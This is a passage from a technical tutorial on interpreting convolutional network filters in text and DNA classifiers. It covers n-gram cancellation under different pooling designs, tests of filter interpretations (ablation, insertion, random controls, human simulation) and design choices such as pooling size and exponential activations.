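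Without ReLU, a sum over windows lets A and C cancel completely. Mean-pooling does the same on a smaller scale, because it divides the sum by the number of windows. But such a network barely detects n-grams. As the filter slides along, each event away from the ends passes through every slot once, so it contributes the total of its row in the slot-score table, whatever its neighbours are. The cancellation is therefore between single events rather than n-grams. In the server-log filter, for example, the session "login, open, write, write, logout" has a summed score of 3 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 13, and moving one write ahead of the open gives 6 + 0 + 5 + 2, which is also 13.

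If ReLU comes before the sum, it sets C's negative score to zero, so C can't offset A and B. The scores for A and B add up, and the order of events matters again. The filter's contribution has the same sign as the readout weight, however many patterns the filter mixes. Replacing ReLU with a function such as tanh, which keeps negative numbers negative, makes cancellation possible again.

Separate readout weights for each position allow cancellation even with ReLU, because the same filter, and even the same n-gram, can count for a class in one position and against it in another. Jiang and Bosch used a network of this kind to predict a student's next action from the previous five. A width-3 filter has three positions in a five-event sequence, and they passed its three outputs to the final layer separately instead of pooling them. A pattern could therefore make an action more likely if it had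 just occurred and less likely if it had occurred two steps earlier. When they later predicted grades, they summarised each filter's outputs with statistics including the sum, minimum and maximum, so low-scoring n-grams could also affect those predictions.

Most text classifiers use max-pooling, and averaging is the second most common choice, according to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*. Accuracy is one reason. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that keeping each filter's highest score worked better than keeping the top 5 to 20 scores or pooling over smaller regions. The paper tested averaging on only two datasets, where it did much worse. Because max-pooling keeps only one score per filter, two n-grams from the same filter can't cancel in the output of the most common design.

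No published study appears to show that unrelated n-grams detected by the same text filter cancel in a classifier's output. Jacovi and colleagues did not test for this, and it could not have happened in their networks. A demonstration would need a network that allows cancellation and two n-grams that one filter scores in opposite directions. Researchers would insert each n-gram alone, then both together, and check that the joint effect through that filter was smaller than either separate effect.

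The closest examples come from artificial networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one unit can store two features with weights of 1 and −1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes five such pairs of features, each sharing a direction with opposite signs. If both features in a pair occurred together at equal strength, they would cancel along that direction. These results show that training can produce this arrangement, but they don't involve n-grams or pooling.

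### Two filters with opposite readout weights

Suppose the server-log network had a second filter with the same slot scores as the first, and the single readout weight of 2 for "review" were replaced with a weight of 6 for one filter and −4 for the other. Both filters would always have the same pooled score $p$, so together they would contribute $6p - 4p = 2p$, and the network would classify every session as before.

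Each filter now looks much more important than the original one did. Without the filter weighted −4, the network would mark all three example sessions for review, and without the one weighted 6, it would mark none. If the weights were 6 and −6, the pair would contribute nothing to any decision, yet removing one filter would still change the class score by 30 in a session with a pooled score of 5.

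*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) calls units that cancel completely in this way a *zero group*. It analyses ordinary networks with one hidden layer, but the argument carries over to filters because two filters with identical scores also have identical pooled scores. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that the opposite readout weights can have any size. Weights of 600 and −600 would cancel just as well, so we can't infer their size from the network's predictions. Weight decay should discourage such large weights. Theiss and colleagues identify conditions under which choosing the smallest weights makes the size of each hidden feature reflect its contribution to the output.

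Even without duplicates, a readout weight can't be interpreted on its own. With ReLU, you can multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide its readout weights by 10 without changing the network's output. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a filter with equal readout weights for every class has no effect on the probabilities. A large contribution also means little if it is the same for every text. Ayers and colleagues therefore left out filters whose activations varied by less than 0.05.

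Filters that do the same job should be judged by their combined readout weight. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) gives the rule that two units with equal input weights can be merged by adding their output weights. In the server-log example, readout weights of 6 and −4 merge into 2. If one filter is a scaled copy of the other, it must be rescaled first. Comparing scores is the best way to find duplicates, because filters with different-looking tables can give every n-gram the same score.

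It is unclear how much this matters in trained text networks. Gong and Ji did not report whether the filters in their correlated pairs worked against each other. Ayers and colleagues added a training penalty on the strongest positive correlation between two filters, to discourage duplicates. One of their complaint filters still had a large readout weight but almost no estimated effect. Cancellation could produce this, but the result isn't evidence of it, because they estimated the effect on the companies' actual responses rather than on the network's output, and correlated filters make separate effects hard to estimate.

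Partial cancellation can also be useful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example where one input contains a signal plus noise and a second contains only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. Both inputs have weights of the same size, but the second, called a *suppressor variable*, carries no information about the signal. A filter can act as a suppressor if it responds to a phrase that wrongly activates another filter. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a similar case in a small trained network, where one unit responds to two features and another inhibits the output when that overlap would be harmful.

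Whether such a filter counts as important depends on what the reader wants to know. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a simple model with one suppressor. Measuring how much the predictions worsen when an input's values are shuffled can give the suppressor importance, while a measure based on each input's covariance with the output gives it none. The suppressor matters to someone who wants to know what the network computes, but it would mislead someone looking for phrases that predict the outcome.

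*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests correlated units in groups, in networks that process DNA, because such units are hard to detect one at a time. The method groups units by the correlation of their scores, and tests smaller groups only if the larger one carries information about the target beyond what the other units carry. The scores can be either activations or relevance scores, which also reflect how the rest of the network uses a unit. This choice matters for cancellation because the activations of a zero group may carry a lot of information that never reaches the output.

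### What to check in each kind of network

1. For any first-layer filter, list the near matches that fall below the threshold. Compare the changed event's slot score with the slot's average, and report the baseline. This doesn't depend on the pooling.
2. Find out what happens between the filter's scores and the readout, and use the matching row:

| Design | Can two n-grams of one filter cancel? | What to calculate |
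|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | No, the higher score hides the lower | The highest score, and the next highest if you remove that n-gram |
| ReLU, then sum or mean | No, positive scores add up | The total of the positive scores |
| Sum or mean without ReLU | Yes, but the cancellation is between single events | The total of each event's row in the slot-score table |
| Separate readout weights for each position or region | Yes | Score times readout weight at each position |

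3. Group the filters whose pooled scores rise and fall together. For each group, add up pooled score times the difference between the readout weights of the two classes you are comparing, text by text. If the filters' separate contributions are large but their sum hardly varies between texts, they are cancelling.

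## Testing whether an interpretation is right

An interpretation of a filter can fail because the label misdescribes the n-grams that the filter scores highly, or because the filter hardly affects the network's output even though the label is accurate. Some tests need only the trained network and a set of texts, while others need new training runs or human volunteers.

### Replacing filters with rules

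The easiest test is to replace the filters with their interpretations and check whether the result still classifies texts the way the network does. *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (Libovický, 2019) did this for networks that classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. The smallest network had 500 filters of width 1, and each larger one added 500 filters of the next width, up to width 5.

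Libovický listed the highest-scoring words in each slot and read a width-1 filter as a check for any of its listed words. For wider filters there were two versions. The AND version requires a listed word in every slot, side by side, and the OR version accepts any one of the listed words alone. Each rule then voted for the class that its filter's readout weight favoured. In a separate experiment, Libovický trained a new linear classifier on the same yes-or-no features. These are the accuracies:

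| Width of the widest filters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 83.4% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| AND rules | 83.0% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| OR rules | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Retrained classifier | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 85.9% |

With filters of width 1, the rules are nearly as accurate as the network. Wider filters raise the network's accuracy by 4.4 points, while both sets of rules get slightly worse, so the rules don't capture what the wider filters add.

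The AND and OR rules are never more than 0.9 points apart, which counts against both. They are very different interpretations of a wide filter, so if either were right, it should have recovered the network's gain and clearly outperformed the other. Libovický also concludes that neither is entirely correct. The AND rules may add so little because a filter's top words can form a phrase that nobody writes. In one width-3 filter, they are "yawn", "disappointing" and "heather", in that order. The OR rules probably add little because the width-1 rules already cover many of the same words.

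A filter adds up its slot scores, so it behaves like neither an AND rule nor an OR rule. In the server-log filter, the two highest-scoring events in slot 1 are open and login, and the two in slot 2 are write and logout. An AND rule built from these events accepts "open, logout", which scores only 4 and misses the threshold of 4.5. An OR rule accepts every pair in the three example sessions.

Even the close match in accuracy at width 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. The network misclassifies 16.6% of reviews and the rules misclassify 17.0%, so they could disagree on between 0.4% and 33.6% of reviews. A test of faithfulness should measure how often the rules and the network give the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

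Another problem is that the retrained classifier learned its weights from the reviews' labels. Its accuracy therefore shows that the extracted words are informative about sentiment, not that the network uses them in the same way. Libovický nevertheless takes the accuracy to mean that the network's performance "can be fully recovered" from the words. At width 1, the classifier is 2.8 points more accurate than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 700 of the 25,000 test reviews. A classifier using a list of sentiment words from a dictionary might be as accurate, and would be a useful comparison.

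Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained decision trees to reproduce a network's predictions from its filters' pooled scores, then measured how well the trees agreed with the network. For a network that classifies Amazon reviews, the trees were fairly faithful, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1, but each needed more than 5,500 nodes, which is too many for a person to read.

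### Removing filters

Replacing every filter at once doesn't show which ones matter. *Ablation* tests a single filter by fixing its output at an uninformative value and measuring how the predictions change. Geneticists often use the filter's average output over the test data. *Deciphering epigenomic code for cell differentiation using deep learning* then adds up the squared changes:

$$\text{influence}(j) = \sum_{x} \left(f(x) - f_{-j}(x)\right)^2$$

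Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$, and $f_{-j}(x)$ is the prediction with filter $j$ fixed. *Interpretable prediction models for widespread m6A RNA modification* sets the filter's parameters to zero instead. Using the average is usually better, because a filter that gives every sequence about the same score carries almost no information, but setting it to zero could still change many predictions.

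When fixing a max-pooled filter's score at its average, the right average is the mean pooled score, because the readout only receives pooled scores. In the example sessions, the server-log filter's mean score over all seven windows is 25/7, or about 3.57, but its mean pooled score is 4.67. Fixing the pooled score at 3.57 gives "review" a class score of −1.86, so the network ignores every session, whereas fixing it at 4.67 gives 0.33, so the network marks every session for review.

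Removing a filter, or ablation, shows how important it is but doesn't test whether its label is right. Pei and colleagues, for example, found many influential filters that matched no known DNA pattern. Ablation also needs a threshold for how large an effect must be to count. In *Discovery of widespread transcription initiation at microsatellites*, the researchers removed each of 50 first-layer filters in turn and measured the network's accuracy with the other 49. They also trained each network ten times, and counted a filter as influential only if removing it changed accuracy by more than retraining did.

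A small effect can also be misleading, because another filter may do the same job. *Cluster-Based Structural Redundancy Identification for Neural Network Compression* proposes that removing a filter does little harm if a sufficiently similar one remains. Suppose the server-log network had two copies of its filter, each with a readout weight of 1, instead of one filter with a weight of 2. Fixing one copy at 4.67 gives the three sessions class scores of 0.67, −0.33 and 0.67. Every decision stays the same, so either copy looks useless when tested alone. Fixing both copies gives all three sessions a score of 0.33, and the network now flags the session it used to ignore. A test should therefore remove filters together if their pooled scores rise and fall together.

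Which filters look dispensable can also change from one training run to the next. *Gradient-Free Filter Importance for Structured Pruning of Compact EEG Networks* compares small brain-wave classifiers trained for 100, 500 and 2,000 passes through the data. When two of these networks were pruned, only 17% to 20% of the filters removed from either one were removed from both, which is close to chance.

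For a mixed filter, it is better to remove one family at a time by assigning each above-threshold window to a cluster, replacing the scores of one cluster's windows with the filter's average window score, and pooling again. The weights don't change, so the other family keeps its scores. If removing each family changes decisions on the texts that contain it, both belong in the description. Texts that contain both families need another run with both removed, because when only one is removed, max-pooling can select a window from the other.

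### Inserting n-grams

Ablation can test only the n-grams that happen to occur in the data. With insertion, the analyst chooses them. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, set out the method for a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind to RNA. They write a pattern $\phi$ into $N$ background sequences, starting at position $i$, and average the change in the prediction:

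$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(f(x_n^{\phi_i}) - f(x_n)\right)$$

The test used 1,000 background sequences, so that a chance pattern in one of them couldn't determine the result. Some were real sequences with their letters shuffled, which keeps the letter frequencies but breaks up the patterns. Koo and colleagues warn that backgrounds unlike the real data can give misleading results.

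Shuffling works less well for reviews, because "perfect" can score highly in a filter slot wherever it lands. Bland real sentences with a low pooled score work better as background text. The score has to be low because inserting an n-gram doesn't change it if the text already contains a better match. The insertion also creates windows that mix the n-gram's words with neighbouring ones. For a three-word phrase in the middle of a text, a width-3 filter has four such windows. One of them may score higher than the phrase itself, so the analyst should check which window pooling selected.

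For a filter that seems to hold two families, there are three kinds of n-gram to insert:

1. **N-grams from each family**, including ones that the analyst didn't use to write the label. These test whether the label covers the family or only its best-known members.
2. **Recombined n-grams.** Someone who believes that the filter detects two exact patterns will expect these to fail, although the sum of slot scores forces at least one of each complementary pair to pass.
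3. **N-grams with one event changed.** These show which slots the filter depends on and which events it suppresses.

*TSPTFBS 2.0*, which predicts where proteins bind to plant DNA, inserted the eight-letter sequence GCACGTGC and all 24 of its one-letter variants into 1,000 sequences that the protein being studied doesn't bind.

The person predicting the results should see only the label, not the slot-score table. The table gives every first-layer score exactly, so predicting from it would test only the arithmetic, not the label. The analyst should also record the filter's score and the class score separately. If the filter scores an n-gram as predicted but the class score barely moves, the label is right but the filter is unimportant.

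### Known answers, new seeds and random networks

The tests so far check an interpretation of one network. To test how reliable the interpretation method is, researchers can build data with a known answer. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes 60,000 random DNA sequences, each 200 letters long. A third contained the binding pattern of the protein ELF1, a third that of SIX5, and a third both. Only sequences with both counted as positive. The researchers also scattered two irrelevant patterns across all three groups as decoys.

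A network with one convolutional layer classified every held-out sequence correctly, so it must have learned the joint rule. Researchers can check an interpretation method against this rule, but the rule doesn't show how the network divided the task among its filters. To test a method for finding mixed filters, researchers could make either pattern sufficient for the positive class, give the network very few filters, and check whether clustering recovers both patterns. Success would still not show that the method works on real text, where patterns overlap and some are more common than others.

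Testing a method on data built from known features can reveal failures that a good overall fit hides. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

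Retraining the network from new random starting weights, or *seeds*, tests whether an interpretation recurs in other networks. An interpretation can accurately describe one network and never recur, because another network can divide the same patterns among its filters differently. Recurrence matters for claims about what such networks tend to learn from the data, but it isn't needed to explain only the network in use. The order of the filters changes between runs, so they have to be matched by their scores rather than by number.

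Another control is to interpret an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A large language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked words in new examples activated that feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. A third version, in which each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, scored close to chance.

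The explanations of the random models may have been correct, since their features tended to respond to one or a few specific words, a pattern that is easy to describe. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model *learned*. Text filters could have the same problem. If the embeddings place "superb" near "excellent", a filter with random weights will give the two words similar scores, and its top n-grams may look like a meaningful group. The control should therefore randomise the filters but keep the trained embeddings.

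The test items can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored marked-word tests for features of the language model GPT-2. Examples that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked words on average, against 1.9 for examples that did. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the non-activating examples, reached 96.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of example), compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of explanations are wrong, but recommends two checks that are just as useful for filter labels. The judge should do better than any rule that ignores the label, and should lose that advantage when the labels are shuffled among the filters.

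### Asking people

Many filter readings are meant for people, so one can also test whether they help people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine ways of explaining a text network's predictions. Their networks had 150 filters of widths 2 to 4, followed by a hidden layer. One set classified Amazon reviews, and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. They gave people three tasks:

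1. Two networks, one of them clearly worse, assign the same class to a text. The person sees what each relied on and picks the more reasonable network.
2. The person sees only the three strongest pieces of evidence from a confident prediction and guesses the class.
3. The network is unsure. The person sees its probabilities and the evidence for and against its prediction, but not the text, and guesses the true class.

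Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. Altogether 367 crowd workers judged the reviews and 121 people, mostly graduates and graduate students, judged the abstracts. A confident right answer scored 1, a confident wrong one −1, and an unsure answer half as much. In tasks 1 and 2, people could also state no preference, for a score of zero. In task 2, "right" meant matching the network's prediction, even if the network was wrong. These are the average scores for five of the methods:

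| Method | Task 1, reviews | Task 1, abstracts | Task 2, reviews | Task 2, abstracts | Task 3, reviews | Task 3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
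| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the network to the words. The last two methods use the n-grams that the filters pooled.

Those pooled n-grams were good for identifying which class the network had predicted, but not for recognizing a bad network. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random text in task 1. So an explanation can be convincing without helping anyone judge the model. People also preferred explanations that highlighted more text, and sometimes rated one lower because a highlighted phrase crossed a sentence boundary. The study left out the threshold method of Jacovi and colleagues, which needs a network with a single linear layer after pooling.

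These tasks concern single predictions. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people about the filters themselves. Each network had 30 filters, and people saw each one as a cloud of the n-grams that pooling had selected for it, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud suggested. The researchers could then switch off unsuitable filters and refit the readout weights.

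The first experiment used the workers' answers to rank the filters of networks trained on just 500 Yelp reviews. Switching off the ten best-rated filters lowered performance considerably, while switching off the ten worst-rated improved it slightly. So people could tell from the clouds which filters were useful.

Switching filters off also helped on unfamiliar data. In networks that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, people rejected about 14 of the 30 filters. Switching those off lowered the networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. Many of the original filters had responded to the names of people who posted often. A good control would switch off the same number of filters at random and refit the readout in the same way.

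The results on gender bias were mixed. In networks that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies, following the workers' judgments reduced one measure of bias from 0.250 to 0.163 and another from 0.338 to 0.149. In networks that detected abusive language, it made the bias worse. Many filters in those networks responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because they were relevant to abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also note that it is hard to decide whether to switch off a filter that detects both useful and harmful patterns. Removing one family of patterns at a time would avoid that choice, unless a single n-gram contains both the useful and the harmful part.

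### Predicting what the network will do

A more direct way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the network's behaviour. In *forward simulation*, they see an input and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the network's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. For example, the server-log network flags the session "login, logout", and people predict whether it would still do so if the user opened a file in between. Someone who thinks the filter detects only "open, write" can't explain the original alert, but someone who knows that it also detects "login, logout" will correctly predict that the alert disappears.

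Such tests are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used four safeguards:

- The explanations must not reveal the answers to the test questions.
- People first make predictions without explanations, which gives a baseline.
- The network is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half, so that people can't succeed by guessing the true class.
- People must answer every question, including those that the explanations don't cover.

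One study tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained undergraduates and collected more than 2,100 answers. On movie reviews, no method clearly improved people's predictions of the model's output. The largest average gain was 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so some of the methods may well help. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, so asking people whether a filter label makes sense is no substitute for testing their predictions.

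Researchers now apply counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges, and treats a drop in their accuracy as a sign that the explanation misled them. A language model could cheaply answer thousands of questions about a filter, provided someone checks a sample against human answers and repeats the test with shuffled labels.

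### A worked protocol

The server-log filter is small enough to go through the main steps by hand.

Writing down the readings before the test prevents the analyst from adjusting the label to fit the results. Reading A is that the filter detects "open, write". Reading B is that it detects either "open, write" or "login, logout".

**Insert the test pairs.** Place each pair between a logout and a login. A logout scores −2 in slot 1 and a login scores −2 in slot 2, so the windows at the edges never score above 1. The test uses both families, their two recombinations and the eight other pairs that differ from one of the families by one event:

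| Pair | Score | Reading A | Reading B | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, write | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| login, logout | 5 | fail | pass | pass |
| login, write | 6 | fail | fail | pass |
| open, logout | 4 | fail | fail | fail |
| Eight other one-event changes | 0 to 3 | fail | fail | fail |

Reading A is right about 10 of the 12 pairs and reading B about 11. Plain accuracy makes both look better than they are, because predicting that *nothing* would pass is right about nine pairs. Balanced accuracy is 50% for that prediction, 67% for A and 83% for B.

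One test is to remove one family at a time by replacing its score with the window average of 3.57. When the score of "open, write" is replaced, the session with the write is no longer flagged, but "login, logout" still is. Replacing the score of "login, logout" has the opposite effect. Reading A wrongly implies that this second replacement would have no effect.

**Comparison with random filters.** Shuffling the four scores within each column of the slot-score table gives 576 possible versions of the filter. Every version lets through exactly three pairs, two that differ in both slots and one recombination of those two. The mixing of two pairs in this filter is therefore not evidence of anything training did. But only eight of the 576 versions let through both "open, write" and "login, logout", so chance is a poor explanation for these particular pairs.

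A general claim about what these networks learn can be tested by retraining. This means training the network ten times from new seeds, with several filters each time, and counting how many networks flag both kinds of session and how many do so with a single filter. If nine flag both but only two use a single filter, the networks reliably learn both patterns from the data, but whether one filter mixes them depends on the run.

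The recorded interpretation should include its exception. On this server, the filter passes "open, write" and "login, logout". It would also pass "login, write", and the network would give a session containing that pair a 95% probability of "review". The interpretation therefore needs a new test if the server ever accepts writes to unopened files.

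## Choosing a network design that favours whole patterns

A mixed filter detects several patterns, but a network can also spread one pattern over several filters. Suppose a network has to flag the sequence "login, open, write, logout". One width-2 filter could detect "login, open" and another "write, logout", and a second convolutional layer could respond when the second pair directly follows the first. The network would flag the sequence correctly every time, but an analyst who read either filter alone would find only a harmless fragment.

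Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) write in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* that the usual assumption of one motif per filter and one filter per motif is "generally not true" without special constraints. How much a network spreads its patterns across filters depends partly on its design, especially the pooling and the activation function after the first layer.

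Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from work on DNA. DNA motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to, usually allow some variation. A position weight matrix describes a motif by giving each letter a score at each position, typically the logarithm of the ratio between the letter's frequency there and its frequency in background DNA. These scores add up like slot scores, so the matrix has the same form as a first-layer filter. DNA also has only four letters and large databases of known motifs, so researchers can check whether a filter matches a known motif. Phrases of praise are much harder to check this way.

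### Planting motifs in random DNA

For *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters. They planted one to five motifs in each sequence, drawn from the binding patterns of 12 proteins. They then trained networks to predict which of the 12 were present. The networks had a first layer of 30 filters of width 19, a second layer of 128 filters of width 5, and then a fully connected layer.

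Each convolutional layer also had *local* max-pooling, which keeps the highest score in each block of neighbouring positions instead of the highest in the whole sequence. Koo and Eddy varied the first layer's block size from 1 (no pooling) to 100, and chose the second layer's so that the product of the two was 100. The later layers therefore received the same number of inputs in every design.

To identify a filter's pattern, they made a table of letter frequencies from its strongest windows and compared it with the JASPAR database of known motifs, using a search tool called Tomtom. Their cutoff allows roughly one chance match for every ten filters. They trained each design five times, then repeated the experiment on human DNA that at least one of the same 12 proteins binds to. These are the results, counting only matches to the 12 proteins' motifs:

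| Block size after first layer | Filters that match, planted motifs | AUROC, planted motifs | Filters that match, human DNA | AUPRC, human DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.972 | 2% | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.966 | 11% | 0.609 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.955 | 51% | 0.601 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.964 | 75% | 0.583 |
| 25 | 98% | 0.973 | 75% | 0.580 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.961 | 73% | 0.582 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.958 | 74% | 0.554 |

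AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen sequence with the motif above a randomly chosen one without it. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative when positive examples are rare.

Without pooling, about one of the 150 filters across five networks matched a planted motif, although these networks detected the motifs as well as any of the others. With pooling blocks of 10 or more, nearly all the filters matched. These figures count filters rather than motifs, so every filter in a network could match a motif and the network could still have no filter for one of the 12 proteins.

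The experiment also shows that a database match can be misleading. With a block size of 4, 45% of filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but only 13% matched one that was in the data.

### Why heavy pooling produces whole motifs

Koo and Eddy explain the result with two filters, one for CAC and one for GTG. Together they can detect CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter. If the network pools over blocks of 3, the second layer receives enough information about position to distinguish the three patterns. With blocks of 20, the second layer can detect only that both parts occur near each other, so it can't distinguish the patterns.

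Training changes the filters only while the network makes errors. If the second layer can assemble CACGTG from its parts, the error disappears and the first-layer filters continue to detect fragments. If pooling has blurred the positions too much for the second layer to do this, the error remains until single filters detect whole motifs. A fragment such as GTG can also be part of several motifs, so a network that splits motifs across filters may have filters that look mixed.

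Three further experiments support this explanation:

- Koo and Eddy pooled over 50 positions but moved the block only 2 positions at a time. This passes on as many numbers as pooling over blocks of 2, but still blurs the positions. 89% of filters matched a planted motif, so the blurring matters more than the amount of data passed on.
- They kept blocks of 2 but gave the second layer filters of width 1, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. The match rate rose from 0.7% to 75%.
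- They trained a network with three convolutional layers and no pooling until after the third. The match rates were 0% in the first layer, 0.6% in the second and 89% in the third, so the whole motifs were in the last layer before the pooling.

Filter width matters less than many people assume. The filters of width 19 were long enough for whole motifs in every design, but they learned fragments when pooling was light. Of the filters of width 9, 3% matched a planted motif with pooling blocks of 4, and 98% did with blocks of 25 (the paper's text gives 93%), though some of those matches covered only part of a longer motif. Even so, *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses filters of width 19 in a single-layer network to learn full motifs. The network's two fully connected layers might also be able to assemble fragments, so the width doesn't guarantee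 that the filters learn full motifs.

However, filters can be too narrow. With width 3 and blocks of 50, the AUROC fell to 0.65, compared with 0.97 for the same filters with blocks of 2. Any given three-letter string occurs about three times by chance in 200 random letters, so finding it is almost uninformative unless a later layer can check what is next to it.

### The price in accuracy

Pooling had no consistent effect on accuracy in the artificial data, but in human DNA, AUPRC fell from 0.626 without pooling to 0.580 with blocks of 25. Koo and Eddy suggest that real DNA contains many more useful patterns than 30 filters can represent if each filter learns a whole pattern. Fragments can be combined in many ways, so the same number of filters can represent more patterns if they learn fragments instead.

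Results from adding filters support this. With blocks of 25, increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 raised AUPRC from 0.580 to 0.637, slightly above the unpooled network. The unpooled network had only 30 filters, so this doesn't show that the pooled design is better. The pooled network with 120 filters also found the motifs of three proteins that the one with 30 had difficulty detecting.

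Extra filters make the list of patterns longer and messier. In the artificial data, the share that matched a planted motif fell from 98% with 30 filters to 89% with 120, because once some filters had learned the motifs, there was little error left to train the others. Several filters can also learn the same motif. Koo and Eddy planted all 12 equally often, yet some ended up with more filters than others, so the number of filters for a pattern is a poor measure of its importance. (For human DNA, the match rates they print for the larger networks are identical to those for the artificial data. This is probably a copying error.)

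Heavy pooling also removes information about order and spacing that later layers may need. *NeuronMotif* (Wei, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a trade-off, with most networks for DNA limited to three convolutional layers to keep them interpretable, although deeper ones predict better.

### Exponential activations

In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) obtained whole motifs without heavy pooling by replacing the ReLU after the first layer with the exponential function $e^s$, where $s$ is the filter's score. They kept ReLU in the later layers. On the planted-motif task, 94% of filters matched a planted motif in a network with blocks of 2, and 95% did in a network with four convolutional layers. With ReLU in the first layer, these designs learned fragments, but their accuracy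 was about the same.

The difference was just as clear on human DNA, where 58% of filters in the four-layer network matched a motif of the 12 proteins with the exponential activation, and 1% did with ReLU. Koo and Ploenzke also changed the activation in a copy of Basset, the network for DNA accessibility. The share of filters that matched any known motif rose from 37% to 62%, while AUPRC hardly changed (0.486 and 0.489).

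They think the exponential works because it amplifies background noise so much that later layers can't correct for it. Training therefore has to make the filters themselves give low scores to everything except useful patterns.

Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose that a pattern scores 10 in a filter that holds all of it, or 5 in each of two filters that hold half, and that the next layer adds the two halves together. Compare the whole pattern with an n-gram that contains only one half:

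| Activation | One filter: whole pattern | One filter: half the pattern | Two filters: whole pattern | Two filters: half the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Exponential | 22,026 | 148 | 297 | 149 |

With ReLU, the whole pattern produces twice the output of the half pattern, whether one filter detects all of it or two filters detect half each, so splitting the pattern has no disadvantage. With the exponential, a single filter's output is 148 times larger for the whole pattern than for the half pattern, but the combined output of two half-filters is only twice as large.

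This fits one of Koo and Ploenzke's controls. A ReLU with a slope of 400 did not produce whole motifs, and making the line steeper leaves both ratios at 2. A shifted and cubed ReLU did about as well as the exponential. For scores of 10 and 5, cubing gives a ratio of 8 for the single filter and 2 for the pair.

The exponential does not prevent mixing. A higher score always produces a higher output, so the ranking of n-grams stays the same. A recombined n-gram that outscored both originals therefore still produces a higher output than either.

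### A separate network for each filter

A more drastic option is to let later layers combine filters only by adding up their results. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) builds a network from independent units. Each unit has one filter of width 19, an exponential activation, pooling over blocks of 7, and two small fully connected layers that reduce the filter's output to one number. A final linear layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, so no layer can detect whether a fragment matched by one filter lies next to a fragment matched by another.

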